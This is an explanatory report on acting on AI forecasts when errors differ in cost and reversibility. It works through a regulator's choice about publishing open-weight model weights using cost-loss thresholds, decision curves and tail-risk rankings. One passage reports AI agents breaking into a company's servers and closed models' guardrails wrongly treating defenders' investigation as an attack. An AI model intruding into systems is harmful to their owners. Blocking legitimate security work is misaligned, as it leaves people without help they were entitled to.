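# Acting on AI forecasts when some errors cost more than others and some cannot be undone

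## The decision, the forecast and the two errors

Decision-making under uncertainty means choosing an action whose consequences depend on facts that nobody yet knows. Weather services, banks, hospitals and regulators make such choices from forecasts, some of which now come from AI systems. A forecast supplies a probability, but the institution must also know what it loses by taking a precaution that proves unnecessary, what it loses by omitting one that it needed, and whether it could undo either mistake.

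An AI forecaster is an AI system that gives probabilities or ranges for future or unknown events. Computers have long made forecasts in narrow fields such as the weather. The newer systems run on large language models, the Hindustan Times reported in September 2026. They read the news, analyze data and can explain the reasoning behind their numbers. That month, an AI forecaster won the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament, for the first time, though a four-month contest doesn't test forecasts of events years away. A forecast from the best human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Other start-ups sell forecasts to hedge funds and governments. At such prices, an institution can get a probability for almost any question it faces, well before it has a rule for acting on one.

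Forecasts made by AI systems are easy to confuse with forecasts about AI. The AI systems that entered the Metaculus Cup predicted the price of Brent crude, which has nothing to do with AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) forecasts AI progress without using an AI forecaster. It puts the test scores of many AI models on one scale and uses a statistical formula to extend the trend of the best models three years forward. It also reports that the same method, used in September 2024, would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed, all of which came from a newer type of model called reasoning models.

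When an AI system forecasts AI capabilities, it is both the forecaster and an example of the technology being forecast. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), researchers asked language models what scores future AI systems would reach on standard tests. The models expected near-perfect results by late 2027 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but disagreed much more about scores on another test, Humanity's Last Exam. Anyone who receives such a forecast has to consider the forecaster's record and the possibility that AI progress will change course within a few months.

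### A regulator and a model's weights

The example used throughout is the release of an AI model's weights. These are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, change it and pass on copies. A model whose developer publishes the weights is called an open-weight model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that nobody can recall the weights once they are out. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, told CBS News for *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that users can also bypass the built-in safeguards. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the risks then spread across borders, beyond the control of the country that allowed the release.

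Suppose that a regulator must decide whether a developer may publish the weights of a new model. Licensing of weights is under discussion, and Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any such regime in the United States should include free-speech protections. An AI forecaster gives a 3% probability that publication would enable serious harm, counting only harm that people could not do just as well with models already available. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this added risk "marginal risk" and cautions that small increments of it can add up.

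The regulator can withhold the weights or let the developer publish them, and publication either would or would not enable serious harm. That makes four outcomes, each with a loss in arbitrary units.

| | Publication would enable serious harm (3%) | Publication would not enable serious harm (97%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Withhold the weights** | 0 (correct) | 4 (false alarm) |
| **Publish the weights** | 100 (miss) | 0 (correct) |

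The names of the two errors come from weather forecasting. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of meteorologists, sorts yes-or-no forecasts into hits, misses, false alarms and correct negatives. Here the words apply to actions, because a forecast of 3% becomes a yes or a no only when somebody decides whether to act on it. A false alarm means taking the protective action when the harm would not have occurred, and a miss means failing to take it when the harm does occur. Meteorologists can usually identify false alarms afterwards, because a forecast doesn't change whether a tornado occurs. But when the regulator refuses to let a model be published, nobody sees what publication would have led to, so the regulator may never learn which of its refusals were false alarms.

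The figures 4 and 100 are invented, but both errors do harm. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies argued in a July 2026 letter that open weights make advanced AI more accessible and help defenders find and repair vulnerabilities. In one case that supports their argument, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, whose staff turned to open-weight models for part of the investigation because the guardrails on leading closed models had misclassified their work as an attack. A regulator that withholds a safe model gives up benefits of this kind. The table assumes that a miss does 25 times as much harm.

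Losses can be measured in things other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness, as Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Elkan insists that every entry in a table of losses be measured from the same baseline. His main example of a table that breaks this rule is a widely used one for bank loans, which has the same pattern as the regulator's. It assigns a loss of 0 to turning away a bad customer and 1 to turning away a good one, but the two losses should be equal because the bank's cash position after a refusal is the same in both cases. Elkan compares two sets of four customers, and the table gives a difference of 6 units between their effects on the bank when the true difference is 8.

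By that standard, the regulator's table would show 0 for withholding in both columns, since it leaves everyone where they were, a gain of 4 for publishing a safe model, and a loss of 100 for publishing a harmful one. The table above instead records how far each action falls short of the best action in the same column. For a single choice the two methods agree, since under both, publishing is worse than withholding by 100 if the model is harmful, and withholding is worse than publishing by 4 if it is safe. Their totals can differ when many decisions are added up. A total from the table above is the loss that better decisions would have avoided, which is not the same as the change in a bank's or ministry's wealth.

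An action's expected loss is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. An action that loses 10 units with a probability of 20%, and nothing otherwise, has an expected loss of 2 units. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Of 1,000 events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 3% probability, about 30 happen. Meteorologists call this reliability. Calibration is a property of a long series of forecasts, not a single one, so a disaster after a forecast of 3% does not prove the forecaster wrong. But if events given 3% happen 10% of the time, a regulator who uses those forecasts can do the arithmetic correctly and still get the wrong expected loss.

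### Why accuracy does not settle the choice

The regulator may be right to guard against the harm even though, at 3%, it is improbable. Elkan gives the example of a bank that may be right to refuse very large card payments even though it expects most of the payments it refuses to be legitimate.

For the same reason, accuracy is a poor measure of forecasters. Suppose there are 1,000 models, 30 of them harmful, and the regulator always follows its forecaster's advice. With one forecaster, it withholds all 30 harmful models and 20 safe ones. With another, it withholds no safe models but publishes 20 harmful ones. Both forecasters are right 98% of the time, but by the table's figures, the first forecaster's errors lose 80 units and the second's lose 2,000.

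In the spring of 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast whether tornadoes would strike each of 18 districts. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, reports that 28 of his 2,803 forecasts were hits, 72 were false alarms, 23 were misses and the rest were correct forecasts of no tornado. He was right 96.6% of the time. Within two months, as Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*, G. K. Gilbert had pointed out that a person who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

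That person would also have missed all 51 tornadoes. Under the regulator's weights, Finley's errors total 2,588 units of damage, and always forecasting no tornado totals 5,100, so the less accurate forecaster does about half the damage. If every error counts as 1 unit, the order reverses, with 95 for Finley and 51 for the other forecaster. Finley avoided 28 misses but added 72 false alarms, so his forecasts do less damage whenever a miss is more than about 2.6 times as harmful as a false alarm. Counting correct forecasts does not take that ratio into account. The philosopher C. S. Peirce recognized this in November 1884, when he published a formula for the average profit per prediction, which Murphy thinks may be the first analysis of what weather forecasts are worth.

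People with authority over forecasts have differed widely on how to weigh the harm from warnings against the harm from missed events. NOAA's *Our Stories*, a history from the US weather agency, relates that General William B. Hazen stopped the tornado forecasts in 1887 because he believed a prediction would eventually do more harm than the tornado itself. In 1948 a tornado crossed Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma, destroyed 117 aircraft and did more than $10 million of damage. The commanding general told his weathermen that nothing like it was to happen again without a forecast.

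False alarms do more harm when there is no spare capacity to absorb them. In *Judgement and Asymmetric Errors*, MacIver imagines a hospital that uses a statistical rule to pick out likely heart attacks and has room for another 20 or 30 patients. A doctor fills those places from among the people the rule told to wait. The error rate will probably go up, but nobody with a heart attack loses a place and some may gain one. The argument depends on the spare beds, because once the hospital is full, every false alarm displaces someone. MacIver also records a friend's objection that a rule which ranks patients by score could fill those beds without the doctor.

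### Costly errors and permanent errors

The regulator's two errors are asymmetric, meaning that they differ in size. They also differ in whether anyone can undo them, which the table does not show. The entry of 100 would be the same even if the regulator could recall the weights the next morning.

The two properties can occur separately. The losses at Tinker were heavy but reversible, because an air force can buy more aircraft. Losing a wisdom tooth, an example from Sunstein (2008), *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, is permanent but hardly a reason for special precautions. Sunstein doubts that a sharp line separates reversible from irreversible effects, and prefers to ask how much it would cost to reverse them. Even a lost forest can be restored if people will pay enough. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, also counts a loss as irreparable when something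 can be done about it, but not enough. An irreversible error, then, is one whose consequences nobody can undo at any cost the institution could bear. This depends on the institution, so a mistake that a large state could repair may be irreversible for a small one.

Sunstein acknowledges that every loss is irreversible, because time runs one way. If the regulator withholds a safe model for a year, researchers never get back the work they would have done with it in that year, so withholding and publishing can both cause permanent losses. But after that year the regulator can still let the developer publish, whereas it could not reverse a release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore advises that if a published model later proves unacceptable, the response must shift to the wider ecosystem.

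The regulator cannot account for permanence just by writing a bignumber in the table, because a permanent harm also removes the chance to respond. Suppose the same model stayed on its developer's computers and the public reached it only through an online service. The harm, left to run, might be just as large, but the developer could ban the accounts responsible at the first signs of misuse, as CBS News reports Anthropic did with users whose work could have supported biological weapons. Publishing the model gives up the chance to act on what one learns later. Economists call the value of that chance quasi-option value, and a larger figure for the final damage does not capture it. Sunstein takes seriously the alternative reading, on which irreversibility only makes a harm more serious. His earlier *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) separates the two concerns in a similar way to the example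 here, with one precautionary principle for irreversible harms and another for catastrophic ones.

The forecast is also least reliable where an error cannot be undone, as with the release of a model's weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* states that estimates of the risk remaining after safeguards are more uncertain for open-weight models than for the same models offered through a controlled service. The regulator has only a single figure, 3%, which may be less precise than it looks.

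The report next covers how to turn the two losses into a threshold for action, rank the harms that compete for attention, and keep the size of the stakes from distorting the probabilities. It then covers how to test the forecaster and set rules for relying on it, how to allow for irreversibility, and how to choose a rule for probabilities that nobody can trust. Finally, it checks all of this against what developers and governments do in practice.

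## Turning the costs of errors into a threshold for action

Let p be the probability that publication would enable serious harm, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss. (The subscripts stand for "false positive" and "false negative", the statistical names for the two errors.) If the regulator withholds the weights, it makes an error only when the model is safe, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it lets the developer publish, it makes an error only when the model is harmful, so its expected loss is p × c_FN. Withholding has the lower expected loss when

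(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN.

Collecting the terms that contain p gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN). The two losses are equal when p is exactly c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), and by convention a tie goes to protection. The rule is therefore to protect when

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. For the regulator it is 4/104, or about 3.85%, and the forecast of 3% falls below it. Publishing has an expected loss of 0.03 × 100 = 3.00 units and withholding has one of 0.97 × 4 = 3.88, so under this rule the regulator lets the developer publish. A forecast just one percentage point higher, at 4%, would reverse the decision, because the expected loss would be 4.00 from publishing and 3.84 from withholding. The rule assumes that the regulator must choose today, so it leaves out anything the regulator might gain by waiting.

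Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the units can be arbitrary. If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule the same way and uses it to test small language models. In one case, a student has passed none of nine courses. Unnecessary academic support costs 100 and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the threshold for offering support is 100/1,100, or 9.1%. Without special training, the models did badly on such problems and chose actions that contradicted the probabilities they had just stated. In earlier tests, the largest models were fairly but not perfectly coherent. An institution can avoid the problem by taking only the probability from the AI forecaster and calculating and applying the threshold itself.

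### The same rule in weather, medicine and machine learning

Meteorologists write the threshold as C/L, the cost-loss ratio. Protection costs C whether or not the bad weather arrives, and anyone who goes without it loses L if the weather does arrive. If p is the probability of bad weather, protecting is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, or when p is greater than C/L. The University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540*, a course for forecasters, uses the example of covering rose bushes against frost. Anders Ångström analysed the usefulness of forecasts this way in 1922, and Allan Murphy developed the model in a series of papers from 1966.

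C/L is the same rule, even though its denominator doesn't add the cost of a false alarm separately, because L already includes that cost. In the cost-loss model, a person who protects incurs C even when the storm comes. A person who fails to protect loses L but saves C, so a miss is worse than the best action by L − C. Putting C and L − C into the threshold gives C / (C + L − C), which is C/L. Adding 4 to both entries in the column for serious harm turns the regulator's table into a cost-loss table. Withholding then always costs 4, publishing a harmful model costs 104, and C/L is 4/104. Dividing 4 by 100 instead would give 4%, which is a small mistake here, but with two equally costly errors the same mistake would give a threshold of 100% instead of 50%.

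Murphy also showed that calibrated probabilities are worth more than yes-or-no forecasts, whatever a user's cost-loss ratio. A yes-or-no forecast is based on a threshold someone has already chosen, usually as a compromise among many users. The regulator should therefore ask its AI forecaster for a probability rather than a recommendation.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought the rule into medicine in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's formula as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is what a sick patient gains from treatment and H is what a healthy patient loses from it. With a B of 100 and an H of 4, the threshold is 1/26, again 3.85%. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the two physicians added the option of a diagnostic test with its own risks, which produces two thresholds. Below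 the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing, and between the two, the doctor should test and let the result decide. A test is worth its risks only if its result could move the patient across the treatment threshold. By the same reasoning, a further evaluation of the model is useless to the regulator if even the worst result would leave the probability at 3.5%, below the threshold.

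Elkan's paper on cost-sensitive learning, the source of the bank-loan example, keeps all four entries of the table in the formula. The cost of a false alarm is the loss from withholding a safe model minus the loss from publishing it, and the cost of a miss is the loss from publishing a harmful model minus the loss from withholding it. The threshold depends only on these differences, so the choice of baseline doesn't affect it, and the version of the regulator's table that Elkan would prefer also gives 4/104. *Tailored Bayes* builds the threshold into the training of the forecasting model.

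### When the forecast is a quantity

Institutions also have to decide on amounts. Suppose the regulator must book places at a secure testing laboratory for next year. Its AI forecaster gives a 40% probability that 10 models will need a place, 30% that 20 will, 20% that 30 will and 10% that 60 will. Each unused place costs 1 unit and each missing place costs 4.

| Places booked | Reason for choosing that number | Expected loss |
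|---|---|---|
| 10 | Most likely number | 48 |
| 20 | Median | 28 |
| 22 | Mean | 27 |
| 30 | 80% quantile | 23 |
| 60 | Highest number forecast | 38 |

The 80% quantile is the smallest number of places with at least an 80% chance of covering demand. It does best here because booking each place is a separate yes-or-no decision. A place is worth booking if the chance that someone will need it is at least 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The regulator should therefore book the 21st to the 30th places, which each have a 30% chance of being needed, but not the 31st to the 60th, which each have a 10% chance.

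In general, the best number to plan on is the quantile whose level equals the cost of being one unit short divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of being one unit over. If the two costs are equal, this is the median. The mean is best when the loss grows with the square of the error, which is rarely the case for a laboratory booking. The economist Clive Granger argued for adjusting forecasts to unequal costs in 1969, and *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) gives the general mathematics.

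Ehm and colleagues point out that it is rarely clear which feature of a range a single-number forecast should report. In the laboratory example, an AI forecaster asked for its "best estimate" could reasonably answer 10, 20 or 22, and all three are too low. The regulator should ask for the 80% quantile or the whole range. Even the 80% quantile is too low if damage grows faster than the shortage, so that being 30 places short does more than 30 times the damage of being one place short.

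### Where the costs come from

Someone has to decide whose losses count before putting a figure on an error. A developer choosing alone might count its own revenue and reputation and very little of the damage to strangers. A national regulator might count only harm at home. If 60 of the 100 units of damage fell abroad and the regulator ignored them, its threshold would rise from 3.85% to 4/44, or 9.1%, and it would publish many models that it would otherwise withhold. Both figures are arithmetically correct, but choosing between them is a political and ethical decision that the regulator should state openly.

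Some losses, such as staff time or lost sales, have a market price, but many of the important ones don't. MSD Manuals' *Economic Analyses in Clinical Decision Making* explains that cost-benefit analysis in medicine depends on an assumed dollar value for longer life and better health. In Machine Learning Times' *The Quant's Dilemma*, Eric Siegel describes a social media company that checks posts for misinformation. The company knows from its wage bill that each check costs $4, and it assumes that missing a false post costs $10. After a lawyer complains about bad press, an executive raises the second figure to $30. Under the cost-loss rule, this lowers the threshold for checking a post from a 40% chance of being false to about 13%. Siegel admits that the $30 came from the executive's gut, and he advises trying several figures to see how much the best action changes.

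It can be easier to ask people for the threshold and work back to the costs. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) starts from the idea that the probability at which a patient would accept treatment reveals how the patient weighs the two errors. Missing a case is (1 − threshold) / threshold times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) point out in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* that a man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not at a lower one, regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

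Another way to set the threshold is to ask decision-makers how much they would regret each kind of error. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) had 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, mark on two scales how much they would regret failing to give a useful treatment and how much they would regret giving a harmful, unnecessary one. The participants also decided whether to treat patients in written cases. Fewer of them chose to treat as the benefits of treatment fell relative to its harms, as the threshold rule predicts. Thresholds based on regret matched their choices slightly better than thresholds based on published medical evidence, though the difference could have been due to chance. This method could mislead a regulator, because officials may expect far more blame for a visible disaster than for a lost benefit that nobody notices.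 Their stated regrets may then measure the risk to their careers.

Past decisions also imply a ratio. Suppose the regulator once withheld a model at a forecast of 5% and allowed another to be published at 2%, with similar damage at stake. Its threshold was between 2% and 5%, so it treated a miss as between 19 and 49 times as bad as a false alarm. This range can only show whether a new threshold is consistent with the earlier decisions, which may themselves have been wrong. The officials may also have privately thought the probability was different from the one on file.

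The cost of a miss should include only the damage that protection would have averted. If withholding the weights would avert only 60 of the 100 units of damage, because thieves might take the weights anyway, the threshold rises to 4/64, or 6.25%. Analysts should also avoid counting the same uncertainty twice, a mistake that Djulbegovic and colleagues find in medical uses of the rule. The regulator's 3% is the probability that serious harm results, so it already reflects the chance that criminals may never use the model. An analyst who also halves the figure of 100 for that reason counts that chance twice.

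The last adjustment concerns credibility. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, calculate the expected cost of a warning system when only some people obey the warnings. If that share is fixed, the cost in their formula is lowest when the threshold equals the ordinary cost-loss ratio. But if people stop listening after false alarms, each one also makes later warnings less useful, and the best threshold is higher. A regulator could face a similar problem if developers came to see its refusals as arbitrary and moved to another country.

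### When people disagree about the costs

*Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio of the two costs as typically subjective, varying from one doctor or patient to the next. The people who advise a regulator will differ at least as much. They need to agree on a figure only if their disagreement changes the action. Here are four invented views of the same release, all using the forecast of 3%.

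| Adviser | How many times worse a miss is | Threshold | Action at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who relies on open models | 10 | 9.1% | Publish |
| Author of the regulator's table | 25 | 3.85% | Publish |
| Public health official | 50 | 2.0% | Withhold |
| Biosecurity specialist | 100 | 1.0% | Withhold |

At a forecast of 3%, withholding the model becomes the better choice once a miss is more than 97/3, or about 32, times as bad as a false alarm. The researcher and the author of the table would both publish, and the two officials would both withhold, so differences within each pair don't affect the decision. The four only need to settle whether the ratio is above or below 32, which is a narrower question than how bad a disaster would be. At a forecast of 12% all four would withhold the model, and at 0.5% all four would publish it.

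Averaging does not settle whether to publish, because the answer depends on what is averaged. The average of the four ratios is about 46, which gives a threshold of 2.1%, so the regulator would withhold, whereas the average of the four thresholds is 4.0%, so it would publish. Nothing in the advisers' views favours one average over the other, so an official who chose between them would in effect be choosing whether to publish.

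### Comparing forecasters across cost ratios

The threshold also makes it possible to compare forecasters by the quality of the decisions they lead to. Vickers and Elkin's measure, net benefit, has the same form as Peirce's formula of 1884 for the profit per prediction. For n cases and a threshold t, it is

net benefit = hits/n − (false alarms/n) × t/(1 − t).

At the regulator's threshold, t/(1 − t) is 0.04, so 25 false alarms cancel one hit. Of the two forecasters who were each right about 98% of 1,000 models, the cautious one had 30 hits and 20 false alarms, for a net benefit of 29.2 per thousand models. The other had 10 hits and no false alarms, for a net benefit of 10. Publishing every model scores 0 because it produces no hits and no false alarms. Withholding every model scores −8.8 because the 970 false alarms subtract 38.8 from the 30 hits.

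A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, so people who weigh the errors differently can each find the net benefit at their own threshold. Vickers and colleagues draw one for 740 men who had prostate biopsies after a raised blood test, 192 of whom had cancer. Using a statistical model to decide whom to biopsy had a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone at thresholds from about 10%, and a higher net benefit than biopsying nobody at thresholds up to about 90%. The researchers judged that most men's thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%. Using the model was the best option across that range, so nobody had to settle exactly how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy.

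The same method puts a second limit on when Finley's tornado forecasts are useful. They beat never warning if a missed tornado is more than 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold below 28%. But when the threshold is below about 0.9%, always warning beats the forecasts. For example, a person who thought a missed tornado was 200 times as bad as a false alarm would have done better to take shelter every day than to follow the forecasts.

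Murphy diagrams, which Ehm and colleagues introduced, compare forecasters by their losses. At a threshold t, the penalty is t for a false alarm, 1 − t for a miss and 0 for a correct action. At 3.85%, the penalties for the two errors are 0.0385 and 0.9615, which are the regulator's 4 and 100 each divided by 104. The diagram shows each forecaster's average penalty at every threshold from 0 to 100%, and a lower curve is better. At any single threshold, it ranks forecasters in the same order as net benefit does. For the two forecasters of the 1,000 models, the curves are straight lines that cross at 50%, where the two errors count equally and accuracy is the right measure. Below 50%, where a miss is worse than a false alarm, the cautious forecaster is always better.

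When one forecaster's curve is lower everywhere, everyone should prefer that forecaster, whatever their costs. *Decisions decisions*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gives an example. It compares the centre's ensemble, a set of many forecasts run from slightly different starting points, with its single high-resolution forecast. The ensemble had greater value at every cost-loss ratio. When the curves cross, users with different costs should choose different forecasters.

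The diagrams also show a weakness in the Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts. The score averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Ehm and colleagues show that it gives equal weight to every threshold from 0 to 100%, but the advisers' thresholds, from 1% to 9.1%, cover only about 8% of that range. A forecaster could therefore have the better Brier score and still lead the regulator to worse decisions.

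CAWCR notes that a forecast has the greatest relative value for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, which is how often the event happens. Users with a much higher or lower ratio already have a good default and seldom need to depart from it, so those regions of the diagram matter little. If 3% of models are harmful, the regulator's ratio is close to the base rate, where a good forecast helps most.

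These comparisons all need cases with known outcomes. A regulator never sees what would have happened if a model it withheld had been released, so it will usually have to judge its AI forecaster on other questions. The cases must also be new to the forecaster. Vickers and colleagues describe a prediction model built from 20 columns of random numbers for 500 patients, which will typically appear to have real skill if it is tested on the same patients.

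### The objection that the costs are invented

Nobody knows that a disaster would cost 100 units and a needless refusal 4, so critics may call these figures falsely precise. But any decision implies a comparison of the two costs, even if no one states them. A regulator that publishes when the forecast risk of disaster is 3% has acted as if a miss were less than about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. A rule of acting only when harm is "more likely than not" treats the two errors as equally bad. Kaivanto and Kwon (2015) similarly argue that the 5% standard of statistical significance in science suits policy decisions badly because it stays the same whatever the errors cost.

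Yamin and colleagues treat missing costs more strictly. In part of their test, they replace one of the two costs with an irrelevant sentence, such as how many minutes the intervention takes. The correct response is to give the probability, name the missing cost and make no decision, because there is no threshold without both costs. This is a good standard for an AI adviser but harder for a regulator to meet, because the developer is waiting and, depending on the law, making no decision either leaves the weights unpublished or allows their release.

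The objection is stronger when the loss could ruin whoever bears it. The Utah course warns that the probability of a catastrophe may fall below the cost-loss ratio, so a client who follows the rule and takes no precaution could be ruined. A good average over many decisions is of little use to someone who cannot survive the first bad outcome. The regulator can raise the cost of a miss to account for ruin, but the new figure would be even harder to defend than the 100 it replaces.

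The analysis may therefore end with a range of thresholds. If the regulator can defend any ratio from 10 to 100, its threshold lies between 9.1% and 1%, and a forecast of 3% does not determine the action. The forecast probability may also be a range, which adds to the uncertainty. The regulator can fix its range of ratios before it sees the forecast. Otherwise, an official who already knows that the forecast is 3% can justify publishing with a ratio of 30 or withholding with a ratio of 35, and few people could say which ratio was wrong.

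## Ranking possibilities by expected loss

An action threshold applies to one decision at a time, but a regulator usually has more possible harms to consider than its staff can investigate. The regulator can rank these harms by expected loss, which here means each harm's probability times the loss that would follow, and start with the largest.

Suppose the regulator lists four possible events for next year across all the AI systems it oversees: an outage of a popular AI service, a fraud tool that criminals build on an open-weight model, the serious misuse from the release decision, and a catastrophe, such as a pandemic that somebody starts with an AI model's help. The figures are invented.

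| Possibility | Probability | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 30% | 1 | 0.3 |
| Fraud tool | 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Serious misuse | 3% | 100 | 3 |
| Catastrophe | 0.01% | 100,000 | 10 |

By probability, the outage comes first and the catastrophe last. By expected loss, the order is exactly the reverse.

The catastrophe ranks first at a probability of 0.01%, but it falls below serious misuse if its probability is under 0.003%. At 0.001%, its expected loss is only 1. A regulator could not collect a track record that would show whether 0.01% or 0.001% is right. Suppose an AI forecaster gave a probability of 0.01% to 10,000 separate events and none of them happened. The chance of that is 37% if the true probability of each event was 0.01%, and 90% if it was 0.001%. Even 10,000 cases would therefore favour the lower figure by only about 2.5 to 1, and the regulator will never have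 that many. It has to test small probabilities less directly.

### What a high rank means

A high rank is a reason to investigate a possibility or prepare for it, but doesn't make it any more credible. The catastrophe ranks first although it is 3,000 times less likely than the outage, and officials who see it there every month may start to think it is likely. Whether the stakes should ever affect what people believe is a separate question.

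Some rankings measure only credibility. *Fast Belief Update Using Order-of-Magnitude Probabilities* (Goldszmidt, 1995) ranks possibilities by the order of magnitude of their probabilities. Rank 0 means a serious possibility, and higher ranks mean more surprising ones. If each rank stands for a factor of ten, the fraud tool has rank 1 and the catastrophe has rank 4. The catastrophe would stay at rank 4 even if it were a thousand times worse. The regulator needs a ranking like this to know what to expect, and also needs the ranking by expected loss to decide what to investigate.

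How best to spend money depends on how much loss each measure would avoid per unit of cost, not on expected loss alone. Here is one hypothetical measure for each possibility, with costs in the same units as the losses.

| Possibility | Expected loss | Loss the measure avoids | Cost of the measure | Loss avoided per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Fraud tool | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 3 |
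| Serious misuse | 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 6 |
| Catastrophe | 10 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 |

The outage now comes first and the catastrophe last. The only measure against the catastrophe cuts its probability by a hundredth, so it just breaks even. But when a large expected loss has no good measure against it, that is a reason to pay for research into better ones. If researchers found a measure that cost the same and cut the probability by a tenth, it would avoid 10 units of loss per unit of cost, as much as the measure against the outage. Some measures reduce several risks at once. A security rule that makes models harder to steal might lower the probability of both serious misuse and catastrophe, and the regulator should add the expected losses avoided from both before dividing by the cost.

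### Looking past the average

Expected loss treats a certain loss of 10 and a 0.01% chance of losing 100,000 as equally bad, which many risk managers do not accept. Rass, König and Schauer (2022), in *Decisions with Uncertain Consequences*, object that the usual formula in computer security, damage times likelihood, gives the same score to two actions with the same average loss, even when the losses from one vary much more. They add that Germany's federal office for information security discourages the formula, partly because it can give an illusion of accuracy.

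Banks and insurers often look instead at value at risk, a quantile at the bad end of the range of losses, such as the 95% quantile. That quantile is 1 for the outage and 5 for the fraud tool. It is 0 for serious misuse and the catastrophe, because each has more than a 95% chance of not happening. A regulator that used this measure would therefore ignore the two worst entries on its list.

Conditional value at risk avoids this by averaging the losses in the tail. For serious misuse, the worst 5% of cases are the 3% with a loss of 100 and another 2% with no loss, so the average is 60. If the probability of the catastrophe is 0.01%, tail averages rank the four possibilities in the same order as expected loss, but if it is 0.001%, the order depends on how much of the tail the regulator averages.

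| Possibility (catastrophe at 0.001%) | Expected loss | Average of worst 5% | Average of worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Fraud tool | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Serious misuse | 3 | 60 | 100 |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 20 | 1,000 |

Serious misuse ranks first by expected loss and by the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes. It ties with the catastrophe when the regulator averages the worst 1%, and the catastrophe ranks first for the worst 0.1%. At 0.1%, the catastrophe stays first whether its probability is 0.01% or 0.001%, so the regulator doesn't need to know which figure is right to rank them. But the regulator has to defend its choice of tail, and the table gives no reason to prefer 0.1% to 5%.

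Rass and colleagues rank whole distributions of losses. They compare the average loss, then the average squared loss, then the average cubed loss, and so on through the higher powers. These averages are called moments. One distribution is worse than another if its moments are larger from some power onward. For serious misuse, the first three moments are 3, 300 and 30,000. For the catastrophe at 0.001%, they are 1, 100,000 and 10 billion. The catastrophe has a smaller first moment but larger moments from the second onward, so it ranks as worse. It would still rank as worse at a probability of one in a trillion, because its moments would be larger from the fourth onward.

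When the list of possible losses is finite, the regulator can get the same result more simply by comparing the probabilities of the largest loss and, if they are equal, moving on to the next largest. In one example from Rass and colleagues, a computer simulates a malware outbreak 1,000 times under each of two configurations of a 20-machine network. All 20 machines become infected in 37 runs under the first configuration and in 10 under the second, so the second is preferable. Applied to the regulator's list, the method ranks the possibilities by the size of their losses, regardless of probability, with the catastrophe first, followed by serious misuse, the fraud tool and the outage.

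According to *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021), this ordering originated in work on critical infrastructure, where avoiding the highest-impact risks takes priority over everything else, even when those risks are very unlikely. It works better for choosing between two designs for the same power grid than for ranking unrelated harms, because the largest loss anyone has thought of will always rank first.

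*Remarks on the tail order on moment sequences* (Bürgin, Epperlein and Wirth, 2021) disproved an earlier claim that the method could rank any two distributions in a broad class. It gives a pair of distributions whose moments overtake each other endlessly, so neither ranks as worse. The 2022 version by Rass and colleagues corrects the claim by excluding such cases. When the possible losses form a finite list, the method can always rank any two distributions.

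Two practical problems remain. Analysts often model catastrophes with heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme losses are improbable but not negligible, and such distributions typically lack the finite moments that the method needs. An analyst can cut off the tail at some large loss, but Rass and colleagues show that the ranking may then depend on where the cuts fall. The ranking can also depend on how an analyst fills gaps in the data. In another of their examples, six experts rate one security system and nine rate a second. If the analyst sorts the ratings into low, medium and high, the first system is safer, because half of its ratings are high, compared with seven of the second's nine. If the analyst instead fits smooth curves to the original scores, the second is safer, because the first system's curve, which is based on fewer ratings, has a thicker tail. Rass and colleagues defend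 the reversal as accounting for the extra uncertainty, although the scores in that thicker tail come from the smoothing and not from any expert.

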